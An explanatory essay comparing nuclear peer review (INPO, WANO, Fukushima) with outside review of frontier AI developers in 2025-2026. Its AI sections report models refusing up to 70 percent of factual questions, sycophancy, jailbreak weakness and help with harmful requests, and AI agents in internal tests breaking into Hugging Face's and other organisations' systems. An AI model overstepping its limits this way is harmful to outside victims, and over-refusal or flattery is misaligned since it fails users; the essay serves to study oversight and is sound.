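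There is a reasonable case for this at the established plants. INPO's teams know a great deal about running reactors, and the plants have performed well for years. If the NRC can rely on INPO for some of the work, it can spend more time on the companies that nobody has reviewed. But Davis-Besse had also looked like a good performer, and the public cannot check Nieh's judgement against INPO's evaluations.

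Cutting inspections could also weaken INPO. If Rees is right that INPO draws much of its authority from the regulator, as the Peach Bottom case suggests, a chief executive who expects less scrutiny from the NRC will find INPO easier to ignore.

The case for relying on INPO doesn't apply to a start-up that hasn't joined. Some of these start-ups may also take an unusual route to an NRC licence, by referring in their applications to authorisations from the Energy Department or the War Department. The NRC has held a public meeting on a staff memorandum about such applicants. Aalo is waiting to see what the NRC will require of microreactors before deciding whether to join INPO, while the NRC's chairman cites the industry's own safety culture as a reason to require less.

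## WANO from Chernobyl to the present

WANO, INPO's international counterpart, uses much the same method in more than 30 countries. Unlike INPO's members, its members do not share a regulator, an insurer or a national public. WANO's hardest test came in March 2011, when three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a plant it had reviewed twice.

### Chernobyl and the founding of WANO

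In April 1986, staff at Unit 4 of the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were running a test when power surged and an explosion destroyed the reactor. The reactor had no secondary containment. Under some conditions, its power rose when the cooling water boiled, or even when operators inserted the control rods meant to shut it down.

Before the Chernobyl accident, a 1975 event at the Leningrad plant had pointed to problems with Chernobyl's reactor design, and in 1983 staff at Ignalina in Lithuania had noticed that shutting down the reactor could briefly increase its power. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the designers, operators and regulators who received this information did not fully understand it and essentially ignored it. American operators had founded INPO to prevent the same kind of failure, after nobody passed on the lessons of the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse.

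Chernobyl damaged the prospects of nuclear power everywhere, so Western companies had reason to treat it as more than a Soviet problem, even though their own reactors had different designs and strong containment buildings. According to WANO's own history, the accident "ended any illusions" that operators could work solely within their own companies or countries. INPO was based on the same reasoning, which now applied across the Cold War divide.

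Nuclear operators founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989. Nearly all of the world's 150 nuclear operating organisations, from 31 countries, came to sign the charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. Lord Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator and became WANO's first chairman, told them it was sad "that we have needed accidents to persuade us". WANO modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. An international team carried out the first peer review in 1992, at Paks in Hungary. WANO now has more than 125 members, which run over 460 reactors.

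Regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo organise reviews and assistance for their own members, and an office in London coordinates them. The division is only partly geographical. *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety* (Stricker, 2012) lists a governing board on which Fortum, a Finnish company that runs Soviet-designed reactors, represented the Moscow Centre alongside the Russian and Ukrainian operators. One large Chinese operator represented the Paris Centre and another the Tokyo Centre. Grouping similar reactors makes it easier to find reviewers who understand them, but the centres can also develop different standards, and WANO later had to work to make those standards more consistent.

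### A WANO review and an INPO evaluation

Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, took part in his first WANO review in 2013 and described the process in Nuclear Engineering International. About six months before a review, the plant sends the team its procedures, performance data, test schedules and self-assessments. The team leader must have reached the rank of plant manager or similar, and brings up to 25 people from other operators, including someone from each regional centre if possible. The team spends at least ten long working days watching crews, touring the plant, interviewing staff and checking documents, and its members compare findings every day. At the end, the team presents the main weaknesses to the company's chief executive.

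An INPO reviewer would recognise nearly all of this. One obvious difference is language, which Kovynev calls a serious obstacle, though he says good interpreters help. INPO's most important criticism of Peach Bottom was that supervisors would not confront or correct their staff, which would be much harder to notice through an interpreter.

| | INPO plant evaluation | WANO peer review |
|---|---|---|
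| Team | INPO staff and borrowed reviewers, sometimes very few at a good plant | Up to 25 reviewers, from several countries |
| Interval | About two years | Four years, with a follow-up after two |
| Rating | 1 to 5, which other chief executives see | A number for the member's chief executive, introduced after Fukushima |
| Who gets the report | The operator and its insurer; NRC inspectors may read it | The operator and WANO's regional centres |
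| Pressure from outside the industry | The NRC | Depends on the country |

WANO does not share its reports with third parties, so insurers cannot use them to set premiums. The American Academy concluded in 2012 that WANO lacked real authority and mainly shared information, and that nobody had created an effective financial incentive for members to improve.

WANO also has no equivalent of the NRC behind it. Bunn points out in *Preventing the Next Fukushima* that the international arrangements made after Chernobyl still left most safety decisions to each country. If a plant ignores a poor review, a demanding national regulator may eventually find the same problem and act on it, but in countries without such a regulator, nothing may happen.

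An accident also harms operators in some countries far more than in others. By August 2012, 48 Japanese reactors were shut down and Germany was phasing out nuclear power, yet WANO's managing director described rapid growth in the industry "despite Fukushima". Operators in countries that kept building reactors had much less reason to feel that their future depended on TEPCO, the Japanese company that ran the Fukushima plant, than American utilities had in 1979 to feel that theirs depended on one another.

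Reviews were originally voluntary. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003) describes a system in which the plant asked for a review and its manager was the customer. WANO later required its members to host reviews. Stricker's 2012 list of members' obligations also includes reporting accurate data, attending exit meetings, and accepting advice from other members' chief executives about the need to improve. The list includes no penalty for a member that refuses. WANO could presumably expel that member, but it would then stop reviewing the member's plants.

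The main advantage of this arrangement is frankness. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, also sends review teams to plants at a government's request. Its findings often become public, which Wahlström and colleagues think makes its reports rather diplomatic. A WANO representative made the same comparison in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, saying that confidentiality let WANO's teams be "far more aggressive and forthright". However, Peach Bottom showed that frank criticism helps only if the operator heeds it.

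### TEPCO's reviews before the tsunami

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake and a tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi. The tsunami flooded the emergency power equipment, and without power the crews could not keep the cores cool.

The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that TEPCO had paid too little attention to evidence that large tsunamis flooded the region about once every thousand years. In 2008, preliminary computer simulations suggested that the company had seriously underestimated the tsunami threat. TEPCO did not follow up on them and did not report them to the Japanese regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

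TEPCO's account of the Fukushima accident lists the outside reviews its plants had received but gives no dates. WANO had reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice, as had the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), an industry body that did similar work within Japan. The IAEA had never reviewed the plant. WANO had also reviewed TEPCO's head office once. The findings mainly concerned operations, maintenance and radiation control.

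WANO did not evaluate plant design, so probably none of these teams warned TEPCO about tsunamis, though their reports are confidential. Reviewers at the head office could have asked what the company was doing about the 2008 simulations, but only if they came after the simulations were run and someone told them about them.

The reviewers would probably have liked much of what they saw. INPO (2012) described the plants as in good condition on the morning of the earthquake, with well-maintained equipment and well-organised work spaces. TEPCO's other Fukushima plant, Daini, about ten kilometres away, kept one outside power line and brought all four reactors to a safe, cold state by 15 March. TEPCO thought the outcome at each plant would probably have been the same if the two had exchanged staff. The company has an interest in defending its workers, but the difference in available power makes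 its claim believable. If TEPCO is right, even a perfect review of how people at Daiichi did their jobs would not have prevented the accident.

However, reviewers can check whether a plant learns from past events without auditing its design, and this is a normal part of peer review. After a flood hit the Blayais plant in France in 1999, European operators strengthened their defences. Japanese operators knew about this, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Daiichi had its own flood in 1991, when seawater from a corroded pipe disabled an emergency diesel generator and kept Unit 1 shut for two months. A review team could have asked what TEPCO had changed after Blayais, and the answer might have led it to the older reactors' emergency power supplies. TEPCO had physically separated these systems from Unit 6 onwards but never did so at Units 1 to 5, apparently because staff thought the work would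 be enormously expensive.

TEPCO also doubted whether its nuclear division had taken outside reviews seriously. After the company admitted in 2002 that it had covered up problems, some audit or inspection was always under way. Employees tried to avoid findings, and when they received one, they dealt with it neatly and moved on. More frequent reviews might have made this worse.

### "Did WANO fail?"

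Laurent Stricker, then WANO's chairman, said within weeks of the Fukushima accident that the industry had been overconfident. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), which summarises his interview with *Nature*, he acknowledged that WANO had applied the lessons of earlier accidents to how people ran reactors but not yet to reactor design. He also criticised safety reviews for assuming that only one reactor at a site would have an accident at a time.

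WANO's managing director was George Felgate, who had presented INPO's description of a good safety culture at the NRC's 2003 workshop. Felgate (2011), in *Post-Fukushima WANO*, a talk to a summer school in Oxford, asked the students directly whether WANO had failed. His slides left the accident's root cause as a pair of question marks, but they were frank about the organisation's record:

- Twenty-one stations had missed the goal of a review every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years without one.
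- About 30 reactors reported no events to WANO at all, although the goal was one report per reactor each year.
- Of the most important events in 2010, 62 percent were directly related to experience that WANO had already circulated or that was otherwise available.
- Performance had levelled off over five years, and the weakest quarter of plants had not caught up with the strongest.

A plant in WANO could miss its reviews for a decade and report nothing. If a reactor in Ohio had reported nothing to INPO, INPO would have had little trouble finding out why, and its members would have had reasons to answer.

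Felgate also told the students that plant age and design were "not the issues at Fukushima". This is hard to reconcile with Stricker's remarks, or with the difference between Daiichi's older and newer emergency power systems. His warning against concentrating only on natural disasters was better supported. A year later, *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012) attributed 16 of 23 core-damaging accidents to human error. WANO's emphasis on people was reasonable for most accidents, but it left a gap that nobody else in Japan had filled.

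On 17 March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident began, WANO told every member to check its plants' defences against floods, earthquakes and a complete loss of power, and to reply by 13 May. By August it had replies for every commercial reactor except those at the two Fukushima plants. They recorded 218 gaps involving equipment that was needed in an earthquake but not qualified to withstand one, and 203 involving missing or inadequate procedures. WANO could get a nearly complete response when the whole industry was frightened, but the replies showed how much its earlier reviews had left uncorrected.

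### The reforms of 2011

WANO appointed a commission of 14 current and former industry executives, none of them from TEPCO. Tom Mitchell of Ontario Power Generation chaired it. Members approved the commission's recommendations in Shenzhen in October 2011, and WANO turned them into 12 projects.

WANO committed to reviewing each plant every four years instead of six, and to reviewing every member's head office. Its teams had previously concentrated on preventing accidents, but would now examine emergency preparedness, the management of severe accidents and the storage of used fuel.

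Design was harder to include in peer reviews. Felgate said in World Nuclear News' *Accident mitigation* that a full design review would be outside their scope, though teams could ask some design questions. WANO adopted roughly this approach. By 2018, reviewers checked how a plant managed its design features but did not evaluate the design itself (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). A team might find that a flood barrier was in poor repair, but it would not calculate whether the barrier was high enough. The operator and its regulator remain responsible for that, and both failed at Fukushima.

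WANO also began giving chief executives a numerical score after each review. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*, a representative called it "a hard measure of performance". Chief executives compare the industry's performance at WANO's general meeting every two years, but it isn't clear whether they see the score of each named plant, as they do at INPO's annual meeting. If they don't, a low score would be much less embarrassing.

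WANO had carried out its first pre-startup reviews in 2003, at the Khmelnytskyi and Rivne plants in Ukraine. It now expected every new reactor to have one before its first chain reaction, and a full review two years after it began supplying the grid. In September 2012 it opened an office for this work in Hong Kong, close to where most new reactors would start. In support of early reviews, Stricker pointed out that the Three Mile Island reactor had been in commercial service for only three months when it melted, and Chernobyl's Unit 4 for about two years.

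Of WANO's reforms, the one meant to increase openness changed the least. WANO promised more "visibility and transparency", but the Nuclear Plant Journal explains that visibility meant telling the public about WANO's mission, and transparency meant sharing information among members. WANO launched a new public website in 2018 but kept its review reports confidential.

Stricker had made a much bolder proposal in 2011, that WANO should be free to disclose its findings if an operator failed to fix the weaknesses it had identified. The effect of Zack Pate's letter about Peach Bottom suggests that the threat of disclosure can work. A summary of the reform plan that Kearney (2011) posted on a nuclear news blog mentioned sanctions for members that did not comply. But neither Felgate's list of the 12 changes nor Stricker's list of obligations, both from August 2012, includes any sanction, though WANO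 may have adopted one without publicizing it.

According to the same summary, WANO would need to raise its staff from 0.3 to 0.8 people per reactor. INPO has about 375 people for fewer than 100 American reactors, or roughly four per reactor, so WANO would still be thinly staffed after nearly tripling in size. NS Energy reported around 2013 that the Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres all needed more people to keep to the four-year schedule.

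WANO has since announced that it and its members successfully delivered all 12 projects. This self-assessment is good evidence that the new programmes exist, but weaker evidence of how well they work, particularly where a plant's managers want to hide something. In February 2012, while the reforms were under way, Kori 1 in South Korea lost all AC power for 12 minutes during a refuelling outage. The station manager concealed this from the regulator and his own company, whose representative had sat on WANO's post-Fukushima commission.

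### Monitoring and the war in Ukraine

Four years is still a long time between visits, and in the 2020s WANO began to monitor plants continuously. Members now send it quarterly data on about 60 indicators from more than 400 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. Naoki Chigusa, WANO's chief executive, said most of these indicators, such as the size of the maintenance backlog, should give early warning of problems. WANO uses the results to decide how much help a plant needs, much as INPO has done since 2014. This should make it harder for a weak plant to go unnoticed for a decade, though a manager willing to conceal a blackout could also submit misleading figures.

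WANO's formal structure has changed less than world politics has. Nuclear News' *Chernobyl at 40 years* reports that the governing board appointed José Gago of Spain chairman in October 2024. *Our history*, an account of INPO's and WANO's origins, still lists Moscow as one of the four regional centres and says Shanghai is becoming a fifth.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 set two of the Moscow Centre's most important members against each other. A decade earlier, executives of the Russian and Ukrainian nuclear companies had served together on both the governing board and the post-Fukushima commission. The entries for these years in WANO's public history cover the pandemic, a new strategy and its monitoring tools, but do not mention the war or its effect on reviews and staff exchanges involving Russian members.

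A review works only if a plant's staff are willing to show their weaknesses to visitors from other companies. Ukrainian operators could hardly do that with a team organised from Moscow, and Western companies would have to consider whether to send their people to Russian plants or admit Russian reviewers to their own. But if Russian operators dropped out, WANO would no longer be able to review one of the world's largest groups of reactors, and an accident there would still affect everyone.

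WANO faces a more basic problem at Zaporizhzhia, where Kovynev once worked. Russian forces seized the plant in March 2022, and Russia and Ukraine both claim the right to run it. A WANO team reports the problems it finds to the chief executive of the operating company and relies on him to fix them, so at Zaporizhzhia it would first have to decide which chief executive to report to.

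## Mutual review among AI developers in 2025 and 2026

At the start of 2025, frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, had no equivalent of INPO. That summer, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried a form of peer review, testing each other's models and publishing the results. A year later, AI agents broke out of company tests and attacked other firms' computers, and the heads of the leading developers began to call for permanent outside review. Most of their plans relied on independent specialists instead of staff from rival companies.

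### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Anthropic and OpenAI ran their tests in June and early July 2025 and published separate reports on 27 August. Each used tests it had developed for its own models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half. Anthropic's team tested OpenAI's public models through its API, the connection that outside programmers use, and OpenAI relaxed some of the safety filters that would have interrupted the tests. Anthropic did the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's team could not use tests that required reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the team's tools did not work with that model.

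Anthropic mainly wanted to find out what harmful things the models might do if they had the chance. A version of Claude played the user, made up surroundings such as a company's files, and kept each conversation going for many turns. Another copy of Claude then scored the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. The scores for helping users do harm came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

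OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, particularly at refusing to help with crime. When background instructions encouraged cooperation, these two models often gave detailed help with plainly harmful requests, and testers usually only had to ask. All the models except o3 were sycophantic to some degree, meaning they tended to flatter users and agree with them. Bowman and colleagues did not consider any of the models, including Anthropic's, egregiously misaligned, meaning badly at odds with what its developers intended.

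OpenAI (2025) concentrated on other weaknesses. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following their developers' instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than o3 at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions, which avoided errors but made them less useful. In one test of whether a model could keep a password secret, Opus 4 recognized the request as a trick and said it would not reveal the password, but included the password in that explanation.

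Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the software's tools in about 6 percent of conversations. Some of OpenAI's tests replayed prompts that its testers had developed against particular models, so they could easily miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Claude also scored many of Anthropic's tests, so any blind spot it had would have affected the results for every model. The exercise was better for finding ways a model could misbehave than for measuring how often it would.

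The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. Neither report gave the other company an overall rating or set a date for a follow-up review. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was better in several of the areas Anthropic had criticised.

An INPO team would have spent most of its time on things this exercise left out, such as how managers respond to warnings and whether staff follow procedures. The exercise was closer to the ultrasonic test of Davis-Besse's nozzles than to a plant evaluation. This is partly a strength, because the testers examined the models themselves instead of relying on the developer's description. But they could not learn how either company trained its models or used them internally.

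Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because the exercises took a lot of organising and each team had to work with models it did not know well. They thought that publishing the tests for anyone to run would be easier to expand.

### Sharing warnings and reviewing reports

INPO's members also warn one another about faults. AI developers have a more modest arrangement in the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. The forum can pass on a warning, but it doesn't send a team to check whether members have acted on it. The Babcock & Wilcox owners' group had the same weakness when it sent Davis-Besse reports on cracked nozzles.

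Developers may also be unsure how much they can legally tell their competitors. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* asked the government for legal certainty that developers could share threat intelligence, testing methods and lessons from incidents, which suggests that existing arrangements had not settled the matter.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun to invite outside reviewers. In October 2025 it published Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by taking harmful actions on their own. An independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, accompanied the report. A review of this kind can expose weak reasoning, but it starts from what the company's staff noticed and wrote down, as the quality auditors' review did at Davis-Besse.

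By June 2026, both companies wanted the law to require outside review. OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, test the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but could release the model without the findings if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would have made large developers hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one.

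### Hassabis's testing body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry fund its own reviewer, a Frontier AI Standards Body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches for market manipulation and licenses people who sell securities. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

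The new body would examine the most powerful models before the public could use them. It would test for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity risks and ways for users to get around a model's safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. It would also cover foreign models and open ones, which anyone can download. Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, and thought the body would need substantial funding to attract first-rate staff and pay for computing.

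Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials on his proposed AI watchdog, which he hoped to have running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised the plan. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar proposal. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, say the Treasury secretary had helped to develop the White House proposal.

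The consequences of a failed test would depend on how closely the new body's powers matched FINRA's. FINRA can punish a broker that breaks its rules, with the SEC's backing. If the new body could only run tests, it would have to rely on publicity or the government to keep a dangerous model off the market.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Two days after Hassabis published his plan, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. The attackers turned out to be AI agents (programs that can carry out a long series of actions without a person directing each one) whose hacking skills OpenAI had been testing. Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

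OpenAI let outsiders investigate the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it. METR examined the agents' reasoning and counted more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged, so it must have had access to internal records. Anthropic's testers had seen far less of OpenAI's models in 2025. But METR investigated only after the attack, and OpenAI could decide what to show it.

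The incidents suggested that testing a model before public release is not enough. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation at the company, so a reviewer who arrived just before the launch would have been too late. Reviewers would also need to see how a company trains and tests its models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, much as William Lee and the other utility executives had treated Three Mile Island as their own problem. He gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow the development of more capable models. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

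### Embedded evaluators and a joint standards body

Amodei's first proposed step was for every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic immediately committed to this and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

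His second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Evaluators would make such an agreement easier to keep, because a company that slows down needs some assurance that its rivals have done the same. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that companies should begin setting standards voluntarily because legislation takes time.

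On 15 September, three days after Amodei's essay, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that would set safety standards. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal. The companies were still considering the plan and had not announced who would see the results or what would happen to a company that did not meet the standards. The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, had already accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel".

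AI developers were unlikely to get a law to guide them. Taha writes in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that President Trump had dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes" and that Congress was too divided to act.

### The White House accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page safety agreement, with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety.

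The signatories promised four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team would check that the monitoring worked. An independent external auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment. A committee of independent directors would receive the internal and external reports and ensure that the company fixed any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or a standard testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and presumably pays for it. The four layers also do not require companies to publish the reports or show them to the government or the other signatories.

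The accord's wording, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), further limits the auditor to assessing whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". A company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed, whereas an INPO team would compare them with the best in the industry. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually give auditors a better benchmark.

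Under the accord, directors would routinely receive the auditors' reports. This improves on INPO's handling of Peach Bottom, where Zack Pate briefed directors only after the NRC had shut the plant. But the directors would face no regulator like the NRC if they did nothing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

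### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the first detailed terms for embedded evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

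METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories. If METR thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the missing information. This gives readers some warning that a report is incomplete, which INPO does not give anyone outside the industry.

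These terms took some negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information about how a company builds a model can be both commercially valuable and important for judging the model's risks, so this conflict is likely to recur. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and disclose any limits on access.

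Most evaluators will see less than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, began here by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can dispute.
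- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar rights to publish. METR is in this tier.

Anthropic also requires evaluators not to own its shares or depend on it financially. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite. In June it had proposed a system for assigning evaluators so that companies couldn't choose friendly ones, which would be useful here. Nothing in the published terms lets METR stop a training run or a release, so its main sanction is a critical report.

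Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed making embedded evaluators one of five elements of a federal law, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace of development. He also explained how a voluntary practice might spread before any law passed. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he said those companies then usually became much more interested in the practice.

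This is a kind of peer pressure, though it works through recruitment instead of a closed meeting of chief executives. In his December commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the effects were usually good, but worried that candidates might mention a practice merely to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. He also considered Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", and if they are, copying them would not achieve enough.

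### The nuclear proposals

None of these plans used INPO as a model, but two academics argued that year that AI developers should do so. One of them, David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, wrote about the idea in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the institute well and has some stake in its reputation.

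Victor distinguishes two purposes of regulation. One is to learn about new risks and teach companies to avoid them, and the other is to impose binding rules and penalties. He thinks INPO succeeded by concentrating on the first, and that AI executives who call for regulation mostly have something similar in mind. He wants the big developers to form their own consortium, starting with the few large companies that operate in the United States and expanding later.

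Unlike INPO, his consortium would rely mainly on its own staff, because he expects AI companies to be reluctant to lend their best engineers or to let rivals' engineers see their secrets. He would hire specialists who care about AI safety and pay them well enough to stay. The consortium would therefore have few of the borrowed reviewers who make INPO's evaluations peer reviews. As a separate organisation, it would be independent of any single developer. He thinks Amodei's embedded evaluators lack this separation and so are not independent enough.

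Victor was less confident than Amodei that the summer's incidents would change much, and doubted that any of them was serious enough to lead to a strong system. In a KPBS radio interview later that month, *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he added that self-regulation had nearly always depended on a government ready to step in, and that INPO's experience was mostly with the risks of operating a technology, not of inventing one.

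Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, proposed something closer to peer review. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published by Live Science in October, he described the developers as hostages of one another. He suggested that they evaluate each other's frontier models before release, share safety information securely and agree on capabilities that nobody should build. Independent auditors would check compliance, and the state would act as "a background enforcer". He noted that Elon Musk had also recently suggested peer review of advanced models before release.

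Bhardwaj's plan would make the 2025 exercise a regular requirement, but with the testing done before release. He also thinks private regulation works only within a wider system of transparency and public authority. INPO meets the public authority condition much better than the transparency condition.

### Three different designs

INPO reviewers, FINRA examiners and embedded evaluators all have more access than the public, but they differ in who employs them and what they can do with a bad result.

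| | INPO | FINRA-style body | METR at Anthropic | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | INPO staff and people on loan from other operators | The body's own specialists | Six METR employees | An auditor of the company's choice |
| Who pays | The operators | Mostly the AI companies | Evaluators may not depend on Anthropic financially | Presumably each company |
| Who sees the results | The operator and its insurer; other chief executives see the rating | At least the body itself | The public, apart from redactions | A committee of the company's board |
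| After a bad result | Pressure from other executives and the insurer | Depends on its legal powers | Public criticism | The board committee sees that the company fixes it |

The government plays a different role in each. The SEC supervises FINRA, so a lenient FINRA would have to answer to a federal agency. The NRC does not supervise INPO, but it inspects the same plants and can shut them down. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a private agreement with neither kind of government backing, so the right to publish is much more important for METR than it would be for INPO.

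A FINRA-style body could compare every developer by the same tests, as INPO compares plants by its criteria. An embedded team knows one company far better and is present while people make decisions, whereas an INPO team leaves after a couple of weeks. But even a team that is always on site can miss problems, as the NRC's resident inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

Embedded evaluators are also less able than INPO's reviewers to spread good practice. INPO borrows reviewers from other plants, and they take what they learn back with them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of METR's team there. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models from the team partly because evaluators may also work for other developers. If the team finds a safety practice at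 Anthropic that OpenAI ought to copy, OpenAI may have to wait for the published report to learn of it, with any redactions Anthropic has required.

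## Whether the nuclear conditions hold for AI developers

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of them about weapons, arms races and treaties. Critics often dismiss such comparisons because AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and is changing unpredictably. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. The comparison with INPO is narrower than most. INPO depended on particular circumstances of the American utilities, and each can be checked for AI developers in 2026.

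| Condition | American nuclear operators | AI developers in 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One accident brought new rules and costs for everyone | Leaders talk as if they share a fate, but customers can switch to a rival | Partly |
| Few firms, all of them members | Every operator joined | A handful lead the field, but they have signed different agreements | Partly |
| Little rivalry | Regional monopolies with few secrets from one another | Direct competitors with very valuable secrets | No |
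| Enough expert reviewers | Hundreds on loan from other plants | A few small organisations | Not yet |
| Agreed measures | Scrams, capacity factor, radiation doses | No common measure, and tests that wear out | No |
| A regulator or insurer behind the reviewer | The NRC and a mutual insurer | Voluntary federal testing and no mutual insurer | Mostly not |
| Reviews that keep pace | Plants change slowly | Findings can be out of date within weeks | Only for management and culture |

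### Shared fate

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI developers are hostages of one another, much as the nuclear utilities were. A disaster at one company could destroy public trust in all of them, while the careless company would bear only part of the harm. Trout works for a firm that insures AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is standard in economics.

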